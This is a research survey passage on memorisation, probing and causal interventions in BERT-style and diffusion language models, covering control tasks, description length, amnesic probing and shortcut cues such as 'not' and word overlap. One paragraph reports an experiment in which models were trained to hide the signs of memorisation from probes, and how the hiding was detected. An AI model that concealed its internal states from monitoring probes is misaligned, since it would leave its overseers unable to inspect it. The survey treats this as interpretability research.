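Suppose models trained on a text containing "Kuala Lumpur" restore the hidden "Lumpur" 99% of the time, and models trained without that text do so 98% of the time. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.01. If the same two groups restore a hidden phone number 60% and 0% of the time, the score is 0.6. Subtracting removes the effect of whatever a model could learn from the rest of the corpus, whether through collocations, grammar or real understanding.

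This makes it the cleanest definition of memorising a text, but also the one that takes the most computation to apply. Researchers can avoid retraining for every text by training a set of models on random subsets of the data and using all of them to score each text. Even so, the experiments described in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) took 400 trained models. The most strongly memorised texts tended to be unusual, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and texts in several languages. This fits the definition, since other documents help little in predicting such texts.

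A low score doesn't show that a model inferred the content. If fifty articles say that Dante was born in Florence, removing one will barely change the model's answer, even if it knows the fact only by rote. Testing whether it could infer the fact would require removing every text that states it. Kassner and colleagues could do this easily in their invented corpora, but in a web-scale corpus it is hard even to find all the relevant sentences.

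### Asking for a fact in reverse

Another test is to train a model on a fact in one direction and ask for it in the other. Left-to-right models that have learned "A is B" often can't supply A when given B, a weakness called the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, report that masked diffusion models have this problem much less. LLaDA, one such model, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing text in reverse.

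One reason is that masked training rehearses both directions. A left-to-right model reading "A is B" learns to predict B from A, but never A from B. With LLaDA's schedule, if A and B are single tokens, A is hidden while B is visible one time in six:

$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

If each name has three tokens, masking hides all of A and leaves all of B visible only about one time in 140. The model also gets some training from examples in which a name is only partly hidden.

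Jeon and colleagues argue that rehearsal is only part of the explanation. They proved that training a masked model in the forward direction also strengthens evidence it can use in reverse. In their analysis, the part of a training step that changes storage shared by both directions also lowers the loss on the reverse question, at least for small steps. LLaDA, Dream and a simple one-layer model all behaved in ways the theory predicts.

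In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary masked prediction with masked training of left-to-right architectures on four reversal tests. Models succeeded only when training had explicitly required them to predict the name that answers the reversed question. Probes and distances between internal representations also suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries, rather than as one fact they could use in both directions.

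Both findings can be true, because a forward training step might slightly lower the loss on the reverse question without making the right answer the most probable one. If so, a good score on the reversal test mostly shows that masked training covered both directions, and is weak evidence that the model inferred one from the other.

The symmetry experiment of Kassner and colleagues also suggests that a model might pass a reversal test by learning only that two names go together. After reading "Ann is the mother of Tom", such a model will correctly complete "Tom's mother is ___" with "Ann", but it will also complete "Tom is the mother of ___" with "Ann". A good reversal test should include the second kind of question, to check that the model has learned which person is the mother.

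### Does memorised text help or harm?

Models can memorise text and learn general patterns at the same time. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger masked models memorised more of their training text before their performance on unseen text began to decline, so memorisation was not just a result of training for too long.

However, storing text takes up some of a model's capacity. Kassner and colleagues trained a deliberately small BERT on more facts than it could hold. It learned about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. In another corpus, most facts followed a pattern shared by a whole group, such as birds being able to fly, while others were exceptions. The small model learned all the facts that fitted the pattern, but only about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, the model learned all of them,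 but its accuracy on the other facts fell to about 90%.

A model that has learned that birds fly doesn't need to store that fact separately for pigeons, so learning general patterns saves memory. It still needs to store exceptions such as penguins, and a model with no memory for individual facts would get them wrong.

For a link between memory and performance on other tasks, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and Zanzotto (2023), in *PreCog*, proposed a measure of how well pretraining covers a sentence. They hide each of its $T$ tokens in turn and count how often the right one is among BERT's top 100 predictions:

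$$\mathrm{PreCog}(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[x_i \in \mathrm{top}_{100}(x_{\setminus i})\big].$$

They then fine-tuned BERT on the GLUE tasks and compared its accuracy on test examples with high and low coverage.

| Task | Coverage above 80% | Coverage of 80% or less |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| QNLI | 83.2% | 79.6% |
| QQP | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 91.8% |
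| RTE | 65.2% | 64.4% |

Ranaldi and colleagues sorted the examples from all the tasks into five groups by coverage and found a correlation of 0.97 between coverage and accuracy. They conclude that memorising examples is a crucial part of BERT's success.

The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because an easily guessed sentence such as "The police arrested the jewel thief" would probably score highly even if BERT had never seen it. Ranaldi and colleagues didn't check which test sentences occurred in BERT's training text. A much simpler measure, the share of a sentence's words that are in BERT's vocabulary, correlated with accuracy at 0.90. Both measures may largely pick out sentences in plain, common English, which are easier for reasons unrelated to memory. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to pretrain models with and without the test sentences, then test them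 all on those sentences.

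## What does it prove that a property can be read from a model's representations?

Papadimitriou and colleagues used probes to read a noun's grammatical role from BERT's internal representations. Many researchers look for grammar and meaning inside models this way, because a representation may contain information that can't be seen in the model's predictions. But a probe is also a trained model, so its success may reflect what it learned in its own training. And even if the representation already contained the information, the model may not use it to fill in blanks.

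### From a frozen model to a score

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. To build a probe, researchers freeze the model so that its parameters can't change, run it on sentences that linguists have annotated, and collect these lists. They then train a small classifier to predict the annotations from the lists and test it on new sentences. The simplest kind is linear:

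$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $A$ and $b$ give each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the labels are parts of speech, the probe might give "noun" a probability of 0.9 for the word "love" in "love is blind".

According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), researchers usually infer that a model encodes syntax if a probe can predict syntax well from the model's representations. They often keep the probe small to limit how much syntax it can learn by itself. They also compare its score with baselines, such as always guessing the most common label or using word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence.

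### Looking for a whole grammatical tree

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for complete grammatical trees. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", "cabinet" and "rattle" are next to each other but three links apart in the tree, because "rattle" connects to "keys", "keys" to "to", and "to" to "cabinet". "Keys" and "rattle" are four places apart in the sentence but only one link apart in the tree.

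Their structural probe tries to recover these tree distances from the geometry of the representations. It multiplies each word's representation by a matrix $B$ and measures the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2.$$

The matrix is all that the probe learns. On sentences $s$ with known trees, training adjusts it to make the squared distances match the number of links, $d_T$:

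$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(i,j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \right|,$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words. If the training works, the squared distance should be about 3 for "cabinet" and "rattle" and about 1 for "keys" and "rattle". For a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words using the smallest total distance and compared the resulting tree with one based on linguists' annotations. Besides BERT, they tested ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions.

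| What the tree is based on | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The low score for plain word vectors shows that the probe can't learn to parse from just any input. BERT also beats the untrained network by much more than Zhang and Hashimoto's trees beat joining neighbouring words, though their method used no annotated trees. The information is also compact, since giving the probe more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement.

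Like Zhang and Hashimoto's trees, these don't show who did what to whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that these distances are designed to show whether two words are grammatically linked, but not the type or direction of the link. Hewitt and Manning also trained a probe for a word's depth in the tree, which shows which of two linked words is higher. But depth can't distinguish a verb's subject from its object when both are one link below the verb.

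The probe may also rely on simpler clues. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it is unclear whether syntax probes find abstract syntax or use statistical factors. It examines how their predictions depend on the distance between words, the depth of the syntax tree and how unexpected each word is.

### When the probe does the learning

A flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling if the representation reveals which words are in the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself, using labels with no linguistic meaning.

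They started with part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same everywhere. "Cat" might always be an adverb and "run" always a plural noun. No model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

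$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

The results below are for ELMo's first layer. ELMo isn't a masked-prediction model, but the same problem can arise with any representation.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

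The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. A version with only ten hidden units did just as well on the real tags and much worse on the random ones.

In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on in the grammatical tree. The random version linked every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

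Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

Random labels are also an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. One possible explanation in the paper is that a representation may still contain information about labels that were assigned at random. If a representation identifies a word, a probe can predict the word's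 random tag once it has learned which tag each word was given.

A control also has to match the shortcut that the probe could take. Word identity isn't always the main risk, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a chain of written reasoning will produce the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes did better than their counterparts with shuffled labels.

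### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

A probe can score well either because the labels follow a simple pattern in the representations or because it has memorised many cases. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that distinguishes these two causes by counting the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations.

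If sender and receiver share a probe with probabilities $p$, sending the labels takes

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

bits. This is the probe's ordinary loss, measured in bits. But the receiver doesn't have a trained probe to begin with, and the cost of providing one has to count too. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, of $t_1$ labels, uses no probe, so with $K$ possible labels each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

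$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(\text{block } j+1 \mid \text{its representations}).$$

Here $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_j$ stands for the probe trained on the first $j$ of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds, and the first block of 100 takes 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on that block gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, each takes 0.15 bits and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe learns nothing from the first 100 labels about the other 900, each of those takes a full bit and the total is 1,000 bits. A probe that learned the labels only after seeing nearly all of them could reach the same final accuracy as the first probe, but its description length would be far greater.

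Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with the online method, using a probe with two hidden layers. Lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With the plain word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which is possible because real tags can depend on context and the random ones never do. Description length correctly showed that the random tags were much harder to learn. Across ten probe designs using the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Another version of the method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the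 probe's parameters, gave similar results.

### How much can an untrained network do?

Even a network with random weights mixes information from different words, and a probe can use that mixed information. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors, replaced everything above them with random weights, and probed for several properties. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the description length in kilobits.

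| Property | Word vectors only | Untrained first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Type of grammatical link | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |

The trained model scores 94% on grammatical links, but a network with random weights reaches 90%. Training matters more for semantic roles, where it raises accuracy by 7.5 points over the untrained network and shortens the description by about two-fifths. If a study reports only the trained model's accuracy, we can't tell how much of it is due to pretraining.

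### A representation can't hold more than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the whole attempt to keep probes weak. They defined the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$:

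$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Any real probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate probability model gives a tighter one. So to find out how much information the representations contain, we should use the best probe we can train. Pimentel and colleagues also find it odd to penalise probes for memorising, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

But we already know how much information is there. BERT calculates its representations from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, and calculation can't add information about the sentence's grammar. It doesn't lose any either if different sentences always get different representations, which is almost certain when the representations are long lists of numbers. So

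$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T;S).$$

An untrained network's representations also contain everything about a sentence's grammar, provided that the network keeps different sentences apart. An encrypted copy of the sentence does too, since anyone with the key can recover the original. Training can still change how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues therefore called for a precise definition of ease of extraction. Description length is one candidate, because it measures how many examples or how large a probe it takes to find the pattern.

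To put probe results in context, they measured the gain over a control $c(R)$ that keeps only part of the information:

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Their main control was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Without any vectors, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. FastText's vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and multilingual BERT's to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was only 0.16 bits. For types of grammatical link, which depend more on context, the gain was 0.55 bits out of an initial 4.48. BERT's vectors reduced uncertainty about parts of speech more than fastText's did in only five of eleven languages. In theory the gain can't be negative, but with limited data the probes could use the information in fastText's vectors more easily.

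A probe can identify a visible word such as "love" from its representation, and so predict its likely part of speech. If the word is masked, the representation at that position can contain only what BERT infers from the surrounding words. Many probing studies use complete sentences, so they don't directly test the representations BERT uses to fill in blanks.

### Information a model doesn't need

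A property that passes all these controls may still not help the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with an experiment on verb tense. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task.

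A probe could still tell past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy in one of these networks, compared with 82.9% in a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense could have been useful.

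Ravichander and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less information about it. Representing tense is more useful to BERT, because it helps the model choose between "walks" and "walked", but a probe can't show whether tense affects any particular prediction.

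Recent work on memorised text found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages that left-to-right models had memorised, such as the opening of a standard software licence, from paraphrases they hadn't. The probes also worked on passages left out of their training. As a control, Rupa and Andy measured how well probes could separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Accuracy on this control reached about 80% in the middle layers of Mistral-7B, so differences in wording could have explained much of an uncontrolled score. Averaged over the layers, accuracy on memorised passages was about 30 percentage points higher than on the control.

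They then removed the direction the probe used from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. At that layer, the probe's advantage over the control fell from 64 points to 16. But the model's log-probability for the memorised text fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, a drop of about a tenth in the typical probability of each token. Reproducing the text therefore mostly did not depend on the direction that revealed memorisation.

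### Removing a property from BERT

Tests of this kind change the representation and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied one to BERT's masked-word predictions. To test whether BERT uses parts of speech, they proceeded as follows:

1. They hid a word, ran BERT on the sentence and took the 768 numbers at the hidden position from the last layer.
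2. From many such examples, they trained a linear probe to predict which of 12 parts of speech the hidden word belonged to. It was right 84.4% of the time.
3. They removed the directions that the probe used. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing $h$ with $h' = h - (h \cdot w)w$. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, for example, the result is $(0, 4)$.
4. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe could do hardly better than always guessing the most common part of speech.
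5. They passed the altered numbers to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

Removing almost anything from a representation could do some damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. If that does as much damage as removing the property, there is no evidence that the property itself mattered. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 57%.

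| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 90.7% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Type of grammatical link | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

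The probe could identify the start of a phrase about as accurately as the part of speech, but removing the phrase information hardly affected the predictions. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to a property's importance. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since its predictions worsened somewhat more when Elazar and colleagues removed the phrase information from the middle layers instead.

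Removing part-of-speech information also affected some kinds of word more than others. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions such as "and", and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the". On nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, and random removal accounted for nearly half of that drop. In some sentences, BERT predicted "say" instead of "of" and "final" instead of "a". BERT evidently needs this information to identify blanks that call for a grammatical word, and needs it much less to choose a particular noun.

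### How the removal can mislead

The last row of the table shows a limit of the method. There are 41 types of grammatical link, so each round removed up to 41 directions, and the total came to 820. BERT-base's representations have only 768 dimensions, so nothing useful remained.

Removing a property may also remove other information, even when a large part of the representation survives. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct part of speech and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%, and they took this as evidence that the missing part of speech could account for the damage. But BERT originally had to infer the part of speech from context, so the correct label gave it more information than it had before, which could make up for other losses.

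In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with more precise ones. For each part of speech, mean projection subtracts the average representation of all the other words from the average for that part of speech, and removes the resulting direction. It needs no repeated training, and for 12 parts of speech it removes 12 directions, whereas the original method removed 240. The table gives BERT's accuracy on hidden words, which again started at 57.0%.

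| Property | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 17.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 13.9% | 4.7% | 34.2% | 56.7% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 33.3% | 54.3% | 48.6% | 56.9% |

For two of the three properties, the original method did less damage than removing random directions, so its results gave no evidence that BERT used them. Mean projection gave evidence that BERT used all three. It also suggests that the original experiment greatly overstated the importance of parts of speech. Removing the 12 part-of-speech categories lowered accuracy by 8 points with mean projection and 24 with the original method. LEACE, which mathematically guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property, lowered it by 7. The main results come from single runs,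 but these differences are large.

Linear methods can also remove too little. A later layer may recover a property from information that a linear probe missed, and Elazar and colleagues sometimes saw probe accuracy rise again in later layers. So if removing a property has no effect, the model may still be using it in another form. The removal also takes out whatever correlates with the labels, even if this isn't quite the property the researchers had in mind.

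A low probe score after an intervention can be misleading too, because the information may still be there. Rupa and Andy trained models to hide the signs of memorisation, and a new probe's accuracy on held-out passages then fell below chance. But a probe that is right 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question becomes 95% accurate if we reverse its answers. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. Since this correction also raises the scores of useless probes, they compare the result with scores from shuffled labels, not with 50%.

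### Pushing the property the other way

Changing a property can provide more specific evidence than removing it, because linguistic theory predicts which words the change should make more likely. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tests BERT on sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The right word is "is", because the blank is outside the clause "the officers love" and the verb has to agree with "skater". If BERT's representation is changed to place the blank inside the clause, "are" should become more likely, because the verb should then agree with "officers".

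Ravfogel and colleagues first trained linear probes to tell words inside such clauses from words outside them, and kept eight directions. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects. This made it less likely that the directions also contained information about number. They then split the representation of the blank into a part $h_N$ that has nothing to do with these directions and a part along each direction $w$. With every $w$ pointing towards "inside the clause", the altered versions are

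$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w.$$

The $h^{+}$ version marks the blank as inside the clause, and $h^{-}$ marks it as outside. The strength of the change is set by $\alpha$, which was 4 in the main experiments. With that setting, an original value of −0.5 along one direction becomes 2 in $h^{+}$ and −2 in $h^{-}$. BERT's later layers then process the altered representation as usual.

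Before the change, BERT-base gave the wrong verb about 8% of the probability it divided between "is" and "are". Marking the blank as inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the share by up to 2 points. The share had little room to fall overall, but it fell by up to 16 points in the sentences BERT had originally got wrong.

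Several controls support the grammatical explanation. Neither change had a significant effect when both nouns were singular or both were plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Changing eight random directions had only small effects that didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also affected sentences with other kinds, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to have a partly general representation of where relative clauses begin and end, and to use it when choosing a verb.

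A probe could read the clause boundary accurately in every layer of BERT-base, but changing the boundary's representation had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8. Probes alone would not have shown this difference.

The effect was also far from complete, as BERT still put most of the probability on the right verb after the strongest change. It may have had other evidence about the subject, or the eight directions may have captured only part of the information about the clause boundary. Multiplying the values by four could also create representations that BERT never produces from real text, although other strengths gave similar results. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest using the same method on semantic roles, by making a model represent the person affected by an action as the one who performed it. For the sentence about the police and the jewel thief, this would test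 whether a prediction depends on who arrested whom.

### Finding features without labels

All these methods require researchers to choose a property in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each representation as a combination of a few of them. It needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, which have masked and visible positions in the same input. It trains one version only on the masked positions and another only on the visible ones. Earlier results from Elazar and colleagues support separating them, because removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12 for masked words, but at layer 11 for visible words.

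Methods that don't use labels still need baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work reporting that automated interpretability scores fail to distinguish trained transformers, the type of network used in BERT, from random ones. A feature that seems to mark words inside a relative clause could therefore be as misleading as a high probe score. To show that a masked diffusion model uses such a feature, researchers would have to change it at a blank, check that the predicted words change as grammar requires, and compare the effect with that of changing a random feature.

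## Which cue does a model follow when a surface pattern and a linguistic rule both fit?

A model that represents a grammatical property may still ignore it when something simpler works. To find out, researchers can fine-tune the model on ambiguous examples, where a surface cue and a linguistic feature both predict the label perfectly, and then test it on sentences where the two disagree. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks this way by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. Here is a simplified version of one task:

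| Stage | Sentence | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | Does it contain "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | The cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | yes |
| Training, label 0 | Cats who are eating mice purr. | no | no |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | no |
| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr. | no | yes |

A model that answers 1 and then 0 on the test sentences has followed the verb, and one that answers 0 and then 1 has followed "the". The training labels fit both rules equally well, so neither model is wrong, and the test measures only which rule a model tends to adopt.

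Warstadt and colleagues summarise the answers in a linguistic bias score. This is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the ones the linguistic rule would give:

$$\mathrm{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the 1s and 0s that agree with the linguistic rule, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the 1s and 0s that don't. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface cue scores −1. A model that follows the linguistic rule on 90% of each kind of test sentence scores 0.8. A score near 0 could mean the model mixes the two rules or has learned neither.

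A model's preference for one feature means little if it can't detect the other, so Warstadt and colleagues ran control tasks in which the labels fitted only one feature. They discarded results from models that scored below 0.7 on the relevant controls. They also built the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising a template.

### Grammar comes early, the preference for it late

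They trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three for each of four dataset sizes, ranging from a million to a billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

Even the models trained on a million words could detect irregular past-tense verbs and the form of the main verb. Detecting adjectives, or telling "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep", took about 100 million words. But on the ambiguous tasks, all the models trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface cue. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the linguistic features with any consistency, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time.

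Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples, in which the label matched the linguistic feature but not the surface cue. The table shows roughly how many counterexamples it took before models began to follow the linguistic rule instead of the surface cue.

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
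| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | close to none |

More pretraining therefore reduces the amount of labelled evidence a model needs. The result also depends on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but strongly favoured capitalisation. When the cue was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature without counterexamples.

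Only one model was trained on 30 billion words rather than one billion or fewer. Other researchers had trained it on a wider mix of text, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of the difference. The features tested are also fairly simple. Warstadt and colleagues dropped a task about antonyms, which comes closer to testing meaning, because even with unambiguous labels only RoBERTa-base could do it.

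### Why the easier feature tends to win

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, suggest that the choice depends partly on how easily a probe can extract each feature after pretraining, which they measured with the methods of Voita and Titov. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises the finding as showing that a feature's influence on decisions depends on both this ease of extraction and the evidence for the feature in the fine-tuning data. If a model can extract who did what as easily as it can identify a word, it may need few or no counterexamples to the surface pattern to follow the linguistic rule. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown this relationship to be causal.

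Experiments outside language modelling fit this account. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), when several features predicted the label, networks tended to use the one that was easiest to decode from the untrained network, sometimes when a harder feature predicted the label better. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained new classifiers on the representations of a network that had learned an easy and a hard feature equally well. The classifiers still relied more on the easy feature, and this bias was stronger when both features were highly predictive.

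### BERT and the word "not"

Real datasets can be ambiguous by accident. The best-known case is the argument task in which BERT used the word "not" as a cue. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) showed how much of BERT's success on the task came from such cues.

Each question gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason for it, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The model then chooses the statement that links the reason to the claim from two options, such as "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT-large's best run got 77% right, close to the 80% average for people without training in the task.

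Niven and Kao measured each cue in two ways. Coverage is the share of questions where the cue appears in only one of the two options. Productivity is how often that option is the right one. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% across the whole dataset. A program that chose the option with "not", and guessed when that didn't settle the matter, would be right about 57% of the time:

$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57.$$

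On the test questions alone, where the productivity of "not" was only 52%, a model using just that cue would score about 52%. So "not" by itself explains very little of BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is" and "do", and in phrases such as "will not".

Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the options and no argument to understand. BERT still reached 71% in its best run. Adding back the reason raised the best score by 4 points and adding back the claim raised it by 2, and Niven and Kao conclude that cues account for BERT's full 77%. That sum is shaky because each score is the best of 20 runs. In the median run, BERT did worse with the reason and the options (57%) than with the options alone (68%).

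Their balanced test is much better evidence. For each question, they added a copy with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so any cue in the options pointed to the right answer once and the wrong answer once. BERT's best run scored 53% and its median run about 50%. The fine-tuned model was evidently not using the argument. But it was fine-tuned on only 1,210 questions, so the result is weak evidence of what BERT represented before fine-tuning.

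### Word overlap in place of entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a different kind of cue in MNLI's sentence pairs. They suspected that models answer "yes, it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. This rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. The table shows three versions of the rule and the accuracy of BERT-base after fine-tuning on MNLI.

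| The second sentence is... | Example where the rule is wrong | Accuracy when the rule is right | Accuracy when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
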